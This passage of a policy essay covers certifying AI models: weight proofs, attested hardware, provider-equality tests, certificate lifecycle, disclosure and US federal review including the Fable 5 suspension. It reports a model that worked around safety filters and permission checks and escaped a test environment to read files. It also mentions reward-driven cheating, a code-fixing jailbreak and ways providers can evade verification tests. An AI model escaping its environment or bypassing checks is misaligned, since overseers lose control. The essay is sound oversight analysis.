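Both systems still have serious limits. Solberg calculates that Sable would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so for now it suits open models. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token. Converting a model also changes it. In one test, Sable's version picked the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time, so examiners would have to test the converted model and customers would have to use it. A proof about the weights also doesn't show that a filter read the request first.

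Even so, the field is moving fast. In September, *Beyond Training* listed this technology among those it expects to take roughly five to ten years. Two months later, FlashProve was producing proofs for a model with 400 billion weights.

### Sealed hardware

Attestation relies on chips that run software in an encrypted area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip takes a fingerprint of the software as it loads. That software can then compare the weights and settings with approved fingerprints and start only if they match. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system that does this. The chip signs a report of what it loaded, using a secret key that software can't extract. A customer's computer checks the signature with the chip maker's public key and compares the report with the certificate.

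*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the examination itself. The auditor loads encrypted test questions into the sealed area and the developer loads encrypted weights, so neither can see the other's secrets. The hardware runs the test and signs a record that ties the score to that exact model and test, and the record goes into a public log. When the model is offered to customers, it runs in a sealed area that checks its weights against the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audit.

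Their prototype ran a model with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 12 cents on a graphics chip without the protection. Newer hardware has removed most of that extra cost. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a slowdown of 1–3% on Nvidia's B200 chips with the right settings, and 30–40% with poor ones. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and they didn't test whether the protection holds.

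*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which an attacker extracts secrets by fitting a device between a machine's memory and its slot. Anyone who obtains the signing key can make uncertified software look certified. Guards at a data centre keep strangers away from the machines, but a certifier also has to consider cheating by the developer or its cloud partner, who may control the building.

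Attestation also covers only what runs inside the sealed area. If Heron's filter runs on a separate server, the chip's report won't cover it. Microsoft's Azure confidential AI service has a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). That is much closer to what a certificate needs. But *Beyond Training* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon didn't offer attestation through their main AI services in May. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working on it with Microsoft, that Anthropic is working on it with Amazon, and that the gap between demonstrations and production systems is substantial.

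### Comparing answers

Outsiders can also test a service without the developer's help. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this for companies that sold access to Meta's open Llama models. They sent each service a set of prompts several times, did the same with a trusted copy of the weights, and counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt had the same token. They then calculated a distance:

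distance = (average matches between two answers from the service) + (average matches between two trusted answers) − 2 × (average matches between one answer of each kind)

Suppose two answers from the same source match at 20 positions on average, but an answer from the service and a trusted answer match at only 15. The distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 15) = 10. To see whether chance could explain it, a tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the service differs from the trusted source.

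In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected altered models 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services, and each check cost less than $1. For Heron, the certifier could collect the trusted answers during the examination.

A dishonest provider can beat this test. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the test did no better than chance when a provider used a compressed model for 20% of its answers. A provider could also recognize well-known test prompts and send only those to the real model. The test can also mistake an honest provider's change in settings for a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a newer test that looks for individual answers that are odd for the claimed model, since an honest change tends to shift all the answers together. A result from any such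 test is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof.

An inspector with access to the certified weights can do much better. The method in *DiFR* (2025) feeds requests the service has already answered into a trusted copy of the model and compares the results token by token. With an honest provider, over 98% of tokens match exactly. About 300 tokens were enough to detect a heavily compressed model almost every time. Heron's trusted copy could stay on the developer's premises, and the inspector could use answers saved by volunteer customers, so the developer couldn't choose which ones to show.

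Inspectors can also read the system prompt, the filter settings and the log of changes, and watch staff handle a staged breach. Two full-time inspectors would cost about $600,000 a year at the salaries assumed earlier. Inspectors see the service only while they are there, so their visits should be unannounced. A certifier should use attestation for the weights, inspectors for the rest of the service, and cheap outside comparisons every day to catch sudden changes.

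### Keeping a certificate valid

Developers don't always know that their own service has changed. *DiFR* describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks, even though it kept the model from choosing its most likely next words and made its answers noticeably worse. Brundage and colleagues therefore want checks at different frequencies: automated monitoring for things that change daily, a review after each release or serious incident, and a deep assessment once or twice a year for things that change more slowly, such as how the company makes decisions.

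An alarm that is too sensitive would trigger needless investigations. Heron's safety case allows staff to miss up to 15% of breaches. Suppose the certifier stages 40 breaches a month and one month staff miss eight, or 20%. If the true rate were still 15%, they would miss eight or more about a quarter of the time, so one such month isn't much evidence of a problem. They would miss 11 or more only 3% of the time, so 11 misses would be a reasonable trigger for an investigation. The certifier should also add up several months' results, or it could overlook a smaller but lasting decline.

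The developer would report serious incidents to the certifier, by whatever deadline the law sets, and each report should identify the exact version of the service. In late 2025, news broke that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, could produce sexualized images of children. Regulators in Europe and the United States acted, but Ristea and Mavroudis say it is still unclear which version produced the images and which fixed the problem.

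The certificate should expire even without an incident. Heron's safety case covers six months because attackers and rival models keep improving. The developer would need to apply for renewal after about four months to leave time for a six-week examination. Two full examinations a year would cost $4 million, so renewals should reuse any evidence that still holds.

A certifier suspends a certificate when it has good reason to doubt a claim but hasn't finished investigating. The suspension should have a time limit, perhaps 14 days, which the certifier can extend if it publishes its reasons. The certifier withdraws the certificate if a claim turns out to be false or the developer has broken the conditions. If the law requires a certificate, the developer then has to stop offering the service. Under a voluntary scheme the developer could keep offering it, though customers whose contracts require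 a certified model would have to stop using it.

### When businesses depend on the model

A sudden shutdown can hurt people who did nothing wrong, as happened to Fable 5's customers when the government suspended access in June. Similarly, when one package, left-pad, was removed from a public code library in 2016, thousands of other programs could no longer be assembled from their parts. A business that has built its customer service or accounting on Heron can't always switch to another model overnight, because the new model may respond differently to the same instructions and the business would have to test everything again.

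The certifier can limit the losses from a suspension by suspending only the unsafe part. Suppose 2,000 businesses would each lose $10,000 a day if Heron shut down, a total of $20 million a day. If the flaw is in computer control, which only 100 of them use, switching off that feature would cost $1 million a day. The certifier could also suspend new accounts first, or restrict Heron to vetted customers while the developer works on a repair.

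A certificate could require the developer to keep the previous certified version ready to run, with enough computing capacity for essential customers such as hospitals, and to practise the switch twice a year. Switching won't help if the old version has the same flaw as the new one, so the most important customers should also test a rival's model in advance. For less urgent problems, the certifier could announce a withdrawal 60 or 90 days ahead.

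These preparations also protect the certifier from pressure. Once thousands of businesses rely on Heron, they will join its developer in opposing a shutdown, and an official who expects to cause $20 million of losses a day will want more evidence of danger before acting. A tested replacement makes it easier for the official to withdraw the certificate while the evidence is still incomplete.

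## What the public and regulators are told

A hospital deciding whether to use Heron can't read the safety case or watch the examiners, so it relies on what the developer, the certifier and the government choose to publish.

### Rules, evidence and reasons

Openness about the rules means publishing what a model must do to pass, such as the biology score at which Heron would fail. Openness about the evidence means publishing Heron's scores and how the examiners tested it. Openness about the decision means publishing who approved or refused the release, and why.

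A company or government can offer its rules, its evidence, or its reasons for a release without the others. A developer's published safety framework contains its rules but not any particular model's results. A developer that posts a model's weights lets everyone gather evidence, even if it never explains why it thought the release was safe. The US government influences releases under rules it keeps private. The White House does not plan to publish its review framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

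Different readers need different information. A rival developer mostly needs the rules, because it has to plan for them. A scientist who doubts the verdict on Heron needs the evidence, and a court hearing an appeal needs the reasons for the decision.

### A 200-page card and a short one

The system card is the main public document about most closed models. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published one of more than 200 pages for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The longest part, at 49 pages, covers alignment, or whether the model does what people intend. General capabilities take up 40 pages, the dangers covered by the company's safety framework 31, the model's own welfare 27, and hacking 14. The description of the training data and process fits on one page.

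The card contains a lot of evidence. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a virology test that includes images, it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts. Anthropic also published conflicting ratings from chemistry experts, two of whom rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in hacking tests.

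Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and for several biology tests it used an early version of the model that had no safeguards and isn't available to the public. Outsiders therefore can't repeat much of the work behind the published results.

The American company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open-weight model, in July 2026. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, calls its model card much shorter than the cards he expects from American AI companies and says a linked document on training data contains "almost nothing of interest". The *Inkling Model Card* describes tests for flattery, manipulation, help with weapons, and consistent behavior across text, audio and images. The company explains its decision to release the weights more fully in a separate post, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*.

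| Item | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (closed) | Inkling (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Seven areas, with scores, charts and descriptions of the methods | Dangerous knowledge, misuse and harmful images or audio, plus a version retrained to comply with harmful requests; the post gives conclusions without scores |
| Failures | The model sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and it escaped a partner's test environment to read files | The post concedes that users can remove the refusals, but describes no individual incidents |
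| Outside examiners | METR, Frontier Design Group, Dyno Therapeutics and others | Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research |
| Redactions | The card relies partly on a risk report that Anthropic published with passages removed | The post marks none |
| Reasons for release | The model is below the higher biological threshold, and safeguards keep the other risks low | The weights are unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models |

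Anthropic's card for its closed model is far more informative, but readers have to trust the company's numbers. Outsiders can test Thinking Machines' claims about Inkling themselves, but they can't find out whether an external examiner raised an objection that the post leaves out.

Open weights don't explain all of the difference. Thinking Machines says Inkling isn't among the most capable models, so it had fewer dangers to investigate. OpenAI published retraining experiments and detailed scores for gpt-oss, which shows that the developer of an open model can disclose much more.

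Cards can also change after publication. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a list of corrections dated 11 June 2026, two days after the release. Anthropic had mislabelled several charts as Mythos instead of Fable, which matters because the two versions have different safeguards. It also revised its description of one set of safeguards. Customers who relied on the original card can use the list to see what has changed.

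### Do open developers disclose more?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers led by a Stanford group started in 2023, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies and 15 areas, from how they acquire data to how they monitor a model after release. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their flagship models. The researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

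*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave IBM the highest score, 95 points, and xAI and Midjourney the lowest, 14 each. Companies that wrote their own reports tended to score above average, which may be partly because they knew where to find their own documents.

The average score on the AI transparency index fell from 58 to 41 in a year. *Do know about the AI transparency index?*, a software developer's summary of the results, lists drops of 37 points for Mistral, 29 for Meta and 14 for OpenAI. The researchers also added new questions and companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the fall in the average doesn't only reflect companies becoming more secretive.

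Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the five open-weight developers scored higher than the eight closed ones overall and in every broad category. But IBM's high score raised the open group's average. If IBM had scored 41, the average for all 13 companies, the open group's average would have been about 11 points lower. A company that publishes its weights doesn't necessarily publish much else. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although anyone can download their models.

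The index covers many things that a certifier doesn't need, such as energy use, and a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe. But some of the information that companies withhold matters for certification. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for basic information about the model, including its size. The whole industry was secretive about training compute, which most laws use to determine which models they cover. A regulator can demand that figure in private, but outsiders can't check whether a model that should be covered has been missed.

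Some developers publish safety documents late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first model card for it about three weeks later. Stanford University (2025) judged both the card and the fuller technical report significantly late, and British lawmakers questioned whether Google had kept its public promises. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 without a technical report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same month without a system card, saying that the model wasn't a frontier model.

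Ziosi and colleagues also find that companies have adopted model and system cards unevenly, and that most don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their models. A certifier could prevent delays by making publication a condition of the certificate. Heron's developer then couldn't open the API to customers until the public entry was online.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Even a detailed report published on time can give the wrong impression. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The figure matters because Anthropic treats a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress, if caused by AI, as one sign that automated research may have become dangerous.

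METR read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

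The 1.5% difference between 1.97 and 2 is much too small to matter when nobody can measure the quantity precisely. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it hid how close the company thought it was to the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

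When METR published its own investigation of Anthropic's research in November, Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it noted that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

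In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that outsiders should have to rely on evaluators' judgment as little as possible. They may have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they should see enough of its evidence to reach their own conclusions. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods, which they find socially and legally difficult to share in private. Scientists outside the industry could join the debate about standards, and everyone could see which evaluators are thorough and which are too friendly to the companies.

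Evidence about automated research partly describes how to do it, so a detailed account of how Anthropic made its researchers twice as productive could help a less careful company do the same. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited time make full openness impossible. METR didn't publish its prompts for the Hugging Face investigation, for example. But a rough estimate of the speed-up is much less useful to a competitor than the methods behind it. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's November documents and evidently did not redact the figure of 1.97, so it would have been hard to argue that the August report had to leave it out.

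### Who controls the evaluator's report?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with private negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings would expose trade secrets and that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to rivals. One idea was to have company staff watch the evaluators, and another was to stop evaluators from working at two AI companies at once.

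In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) reports sources' claims that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though one source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting approval over entire reports and said it normally removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts.

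Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its assessments. The company argued it couldn't publish everything itself because some information would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see more of this information and share evidence and conclusions with the public.

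Anthropic's exception for new firms is worrying because those firms have the least bargaining power. A certifier choosing Heron's examiners at random would often pick one that had never worked with the developer. The certifier's standard contract should therefore give every examiner the same publication rights from the first day.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, an evaluation group, shows how such rights can work. On 16 November OpenAI engaged four outside organizations for a first round of assessments, and Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each removal affects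 its conclusions.

The rule for conversations is stricter. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that a safety monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish that only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo independently verifies it. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but also lets it block a true statement by declining to confirm it. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

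### How far each reason for secrecy goes

Companies and governments have four main reasons for keeping safety information secret, and none of them justifies hiding a whole examination.

**Trade secrets** cover how a developer made Heron, including its training recipe and the layout of its computers. They don't cover the fact that Heron failed a test, however embarrassing. But one of Reuters' sources, who knew of past dealings with the companies, said that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, a reward that taught Heron to cheat might be part of a valuable training method. The examiner could report that training rewarded cheating, how often it did so, and whether the developer fixed it, without publishing the code. Trade secrets lose their value quickly in a field where a new model appears every few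 months, so redactions made to protect them could end after a year unless the developer shows they are still needed.

Preventing misuse is the best reason for secrecy, but only a small part of the evidence would show someone how to misuse a model. The certifier can withhold details such as the exact wording that got past a filter and still publish the score, the limit and the number of attempts. Keeping an attack method secret delays attackers less when the model is open, because anyone with the weights can search for it on their own computer.

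Classified tests may draw on knowledge of real weapons programmes, so officials can't publish the questions. They can usually publish the general subject, whether the model passed and who ran the test. If even revealing whether the model passed would give away sensitive information, the developer should be able to ask an independent reviewer with a security clearance to check the result. Otherwise the developer could lose permission to release a model and never learn that the test was faulty.

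Published test questions can end up in a model's training data, even by accident, and inflate its score. A certifier could therefore keep its current questions private and publish them once it has replaced them. In the meantime, it could disclose how many questions there are, what subjects they cover and how it marks the answers. It could also give the current questions to a few outside researchers under a confidentiality agreement, so that they could check for flawed ones.

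### A public register with two private files

A certifier could follow these rules by keeping three sets of records. The first would be a public register that anyone could search, with a short entry for every decision. Regulators would also have a file containing the complete safety case, the examiners' unredacted reports, the contracts and the log of changes. The pathogen details, working attacks and classified results would be in a sealed file that only a few named people could open.

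The sealed file would be an obvious target for thieves, especially if one office held every developer's secrets. Some of the documents could stay in a secure room at the developer's premises. The certifier would keep only a cryptographic fingerprint of those, which it could use later to check that nobody had changed or swapped them.

The register needs to identify exactly what the certifier examined. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) opens with the model's name, the legal name of its provider, the release date, the licence and the intended uses. A register entry would include these details and add the fingerprint of the weights and, for an API, a list of the safeguards.

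Here is how the two versions of Heron might appear, using the figures from earlier and some invented details:

| Field | Heron through the API | Heron as a download |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Heron 1.0, weights fingerprint 7c1e…, safeguard list 12 | Heron 1.0, weights fingerprint 7c1e… |
| Release type | Any customer, through the developer's own service | Anyone, as a file |
| Examiners | Examiner A, which the certifier picked at random; Examiner B repeated a tenth of the tests | The same |
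| Funding | $2 million from the common fund | $3 million from the common fund, including retraining |
| Criteria | A novice using the service gets no serious help towards a biological weapon | The worst version examiners can build scores no more than 60 in biology |
| Result | **Approved.** None of 3,000 attacks succeeded; staff closed 38 of 40 staged breaches within an hour | **Refused.** The retrained model scored 63 with tools |
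| Conditions | At most one hour of reasoning; no control of computers; the developer reports changes to the safeguards | None, because there is no certificate; the developer may appeal or submit a changed model |
| Dissent | Examiner B notes that the staff never faced an attacker skilled enough to beat the filters | Examiner A would approve it, because an existing open model scores 58 after the same treatment |
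| Left out | The wording of the attacks; the redaction reviewer agrees | The biology questions and retraining data; the redaction reviewer agrees |
| Expiry | 1 August 2027, six months after approval | Not applicable |

A hospital could read this in a few minutes and learn much more than it would from the word "certified". It would see that the approval doesn't cover computer control and that one examiner has doubts about how well the staff would cope with a skilled attacker. A hospital that wanted to run Heron on its own machines would learn that the downloadable version had failed, and by how much.

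If the download had passed, its entry would need a notice that copies keep working after the certificate expires. The entry should stay online permanently, because people may still find the file years later.

The certifier should publish its reasons for refusing a release at the same time as it informs the developer. Developers may object because publication could hurt their share price, but if the certifier stays silent, they can describe the refusal however they like. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 of the agency's letters refusing new drugs with what the companies had told the public. In 11 cases the companies had issued no press release, and overall their announcements covered only 14% of the points in the letters.

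The register should record dissent because a single verdict can hide serious disagreement. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, METR considered a staff survey too small and too crudely worded to reveal much about the overall risk. Readers who saw only Anthropic's conclusion would not have known that an informed outsider found the argument weak.

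The register could also list examiners the developer turned away. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A developer may have a good reason to refuse, such as a shortage of time or a test that duplicates another, and could give that reason in the entry for readers to judge.

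### Who checks the redactions?

METR has already checked redactions for one company, Anthropic, which gave it both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a pilot risk report in 2025. METR (2025) concluded that the publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. Comparing the two versions is fairly simple, and it gives readers a reason to believe that the redactions don't hide a serious problem.

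A review of redactions misses anything the author never put in the report, so a report with no redactions can conceal more than a heavily redacted one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers a report that relied substantially on private tests and monitoring but had no specific redactions for METR to assess. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

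When a US agency refuses to release documents under the Freedom of Information Act, a judge can read them in private and can also order the agency to list what it is withholding and justify each item. This list is called a Vaughn index, after a 1973 case. METR's table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss is a similar list for an AI company.

For Heron, the certifier should appoint a redaction reviewer who isn't one of the examiners, because examiners who work in a developer's offices may want to stay on good terms with it. The common fund would pay the reviewer. Two weeks of a specialist's time at the salary assumed earlier would cost about $12,000, less than 1% of the cost of the examination. Someone with the right clearance would have to check the classified parts.

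The reviewer would read both versions and the list of evidence that neither includes, then publish an opinion on whether each omission has an acceptable reason. The reviewer would also ask whether someone who saw only the public version would understand the risk the same way as someone who saw the other version. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably have failed that test, even though the sentence had no redactions.

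If the developer and the reviewer disagree about whether to publish a passage, the certifier should decide within a fixed time, such as 14 days. The passage would stay hidden until then, because publication can't be undone. The rest of the entry would go online on schedule with a note about the dispute, so that the developer couldn't delay an unfavourable verdict by arguing over a paragraph.

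## Federal review of model releases in the United States

No American law requires anyone to approve a frontier model before its release. The federal government still shaped several releases in 2026, though it had few tools for doing so at first. On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Trump revoked a Biden administration order that had required AI companies to test their models and share the results. That July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for cutting burdensome rules, as Gao (2026) recounts in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

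### Five agreements and an abandoned draft

On 5 May 2026, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had signed similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and had since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put fast innovation ahead of guardrails.

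All five agreements are voluntary, and CAISI can't use them to stop a release. If Heron's developer signed one and CAISI found a serious flaw, the developer could still release the model.

The White House was already going further than testing. Around the same time, it opposed Anthropic's plan to let another 70 organizations use Mythos Preview. It cited national security, but also a concern unrelated to the model's safety, namely that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve both those users and the government.

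Officials were also drafting an executive order, which the administration dropped on 21 May. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Accounts differ on whether companies could have refused. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, describes a "mandatory 90-day pre-release government review gate".

Review was probably voluntary under the draft order that Politico published on 22 May, as it is under the order Trump signed in June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, says the two are nearly identical. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable differences. The signed order cut the 90 days to 30 (some people in the industry had wanted 14) and added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult. Neither change made a compulsory review voluntary.

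### What the June order set up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Much of the text, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about protecting government computers and coordinating repairs to flawed software. Section 3 deals with new AI models and gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can hack.
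2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that description.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

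The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though people often describe this as a 30-day review before public release. If Heron's developer plans to give the model to 20 security companies on 1 March, the government could have it from 30 January. The order doesn't specify how long the security companies would have Heron before everyone else, so the public might wait much longer than 30 days.

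Thirty days is also shorter than the six-week examination assumed earlier for Heron. Officials could run hacking tests in that time, but they would struggle to also mount a full attack on the safeguards, check the developer's records and have a second team repeat the tests.

The benchmark covers only hacking. If Heron were average at hacking but excellent at virology, it might never become a covered frontier model, and the process wouldn't apply to it.

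A larger gap is that the order sets no safety standard for models to meet. The NSA's threshold determines which models officials may want to look at, but not how safe those models must be or who decides when the 30 days are over. Being covered is therefore almost the opposite of being certified, because it means a model is capable enough to worry about.

Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause only stops officials from using Section 3 as the legal basis for a licence. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers they have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

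### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, and the less restricted Mythos 5 for security partners, on Tuesday, 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, says the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

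The directive covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut both models down for everyone worldwide.

Lutnick's letter didn't explain the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials had given the company only spoken evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique consisted largely of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

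Anthropic said it would obey but that such a narrow finding didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It also repeated that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Anthropic gave more details at the end of the month in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested on the exploit, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, produced the same demonstration.

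If the company's account is right, suspending Fable 5 took almost nothing away from attackers. But it took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who had been using it, even though the Amazon report concerned Fable 5's safeguards. The company was losing money every day when it gave this account, and the government never published its own evidence.

Commerce eased the controls in two steps. In a second letter on 26 June, it said that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that Lutnick had found appropriate safeguards against "diversion risks" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organizations on an attached list, which Anthropic described in a statement in Fortune (2026) as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Commerce lifted the controls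 on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

The Commerce Department said little in public about its reasons. Its spokesman, Benno Kass, said officials had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security". Lutnick announced on social media that the controls had ended after coordination with others in government and Anthropic, according to GovConWire.

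The visible change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to block the Amazon technique. It did so in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought so highly of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the model had to be offline for 19 days. But CAISI's report isn't public, so outsiders can't check Anthropic's summary.

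Anthropic also promised that for future releases it would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work beside government testers, supply computing power, and quickly report significant jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). Some of this continued earlier cooperation. The letter of 26 June also mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but gave no details. With its best products offline, Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse such terms.

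In response to the dispute, Anthropic pointed out that governments have no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before they act, and it started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on added ability. A certifier could publish a similar scale in advance and state which score would trigger a suspension.

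### Is an answer an export?

Lutnick's directive was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law allows such a broad directive. The rule Lutnick cited is about military-intelligence users in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but the directive covered nearly every foreigner.

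It is also unclear whether anything was exported. Under US rules, revealing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the weights or source code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't enough to count as an export.

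The government's best reply would be that a foreign company could distill Fable 5 by asking it millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of distillation. The essay answers by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, yet this rule doesn't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as an export.

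Export law seems to fit open-weight models better than closed ones, because a person who downloads Heron's weights gets the technology itself. According to the essay, access to weights probably counts as a release of technology. But the rules exempt software that is already widely available, so the government would have to act before the weights were posted. In practice, the government used the law against two closed models, where its legal case was weaker.

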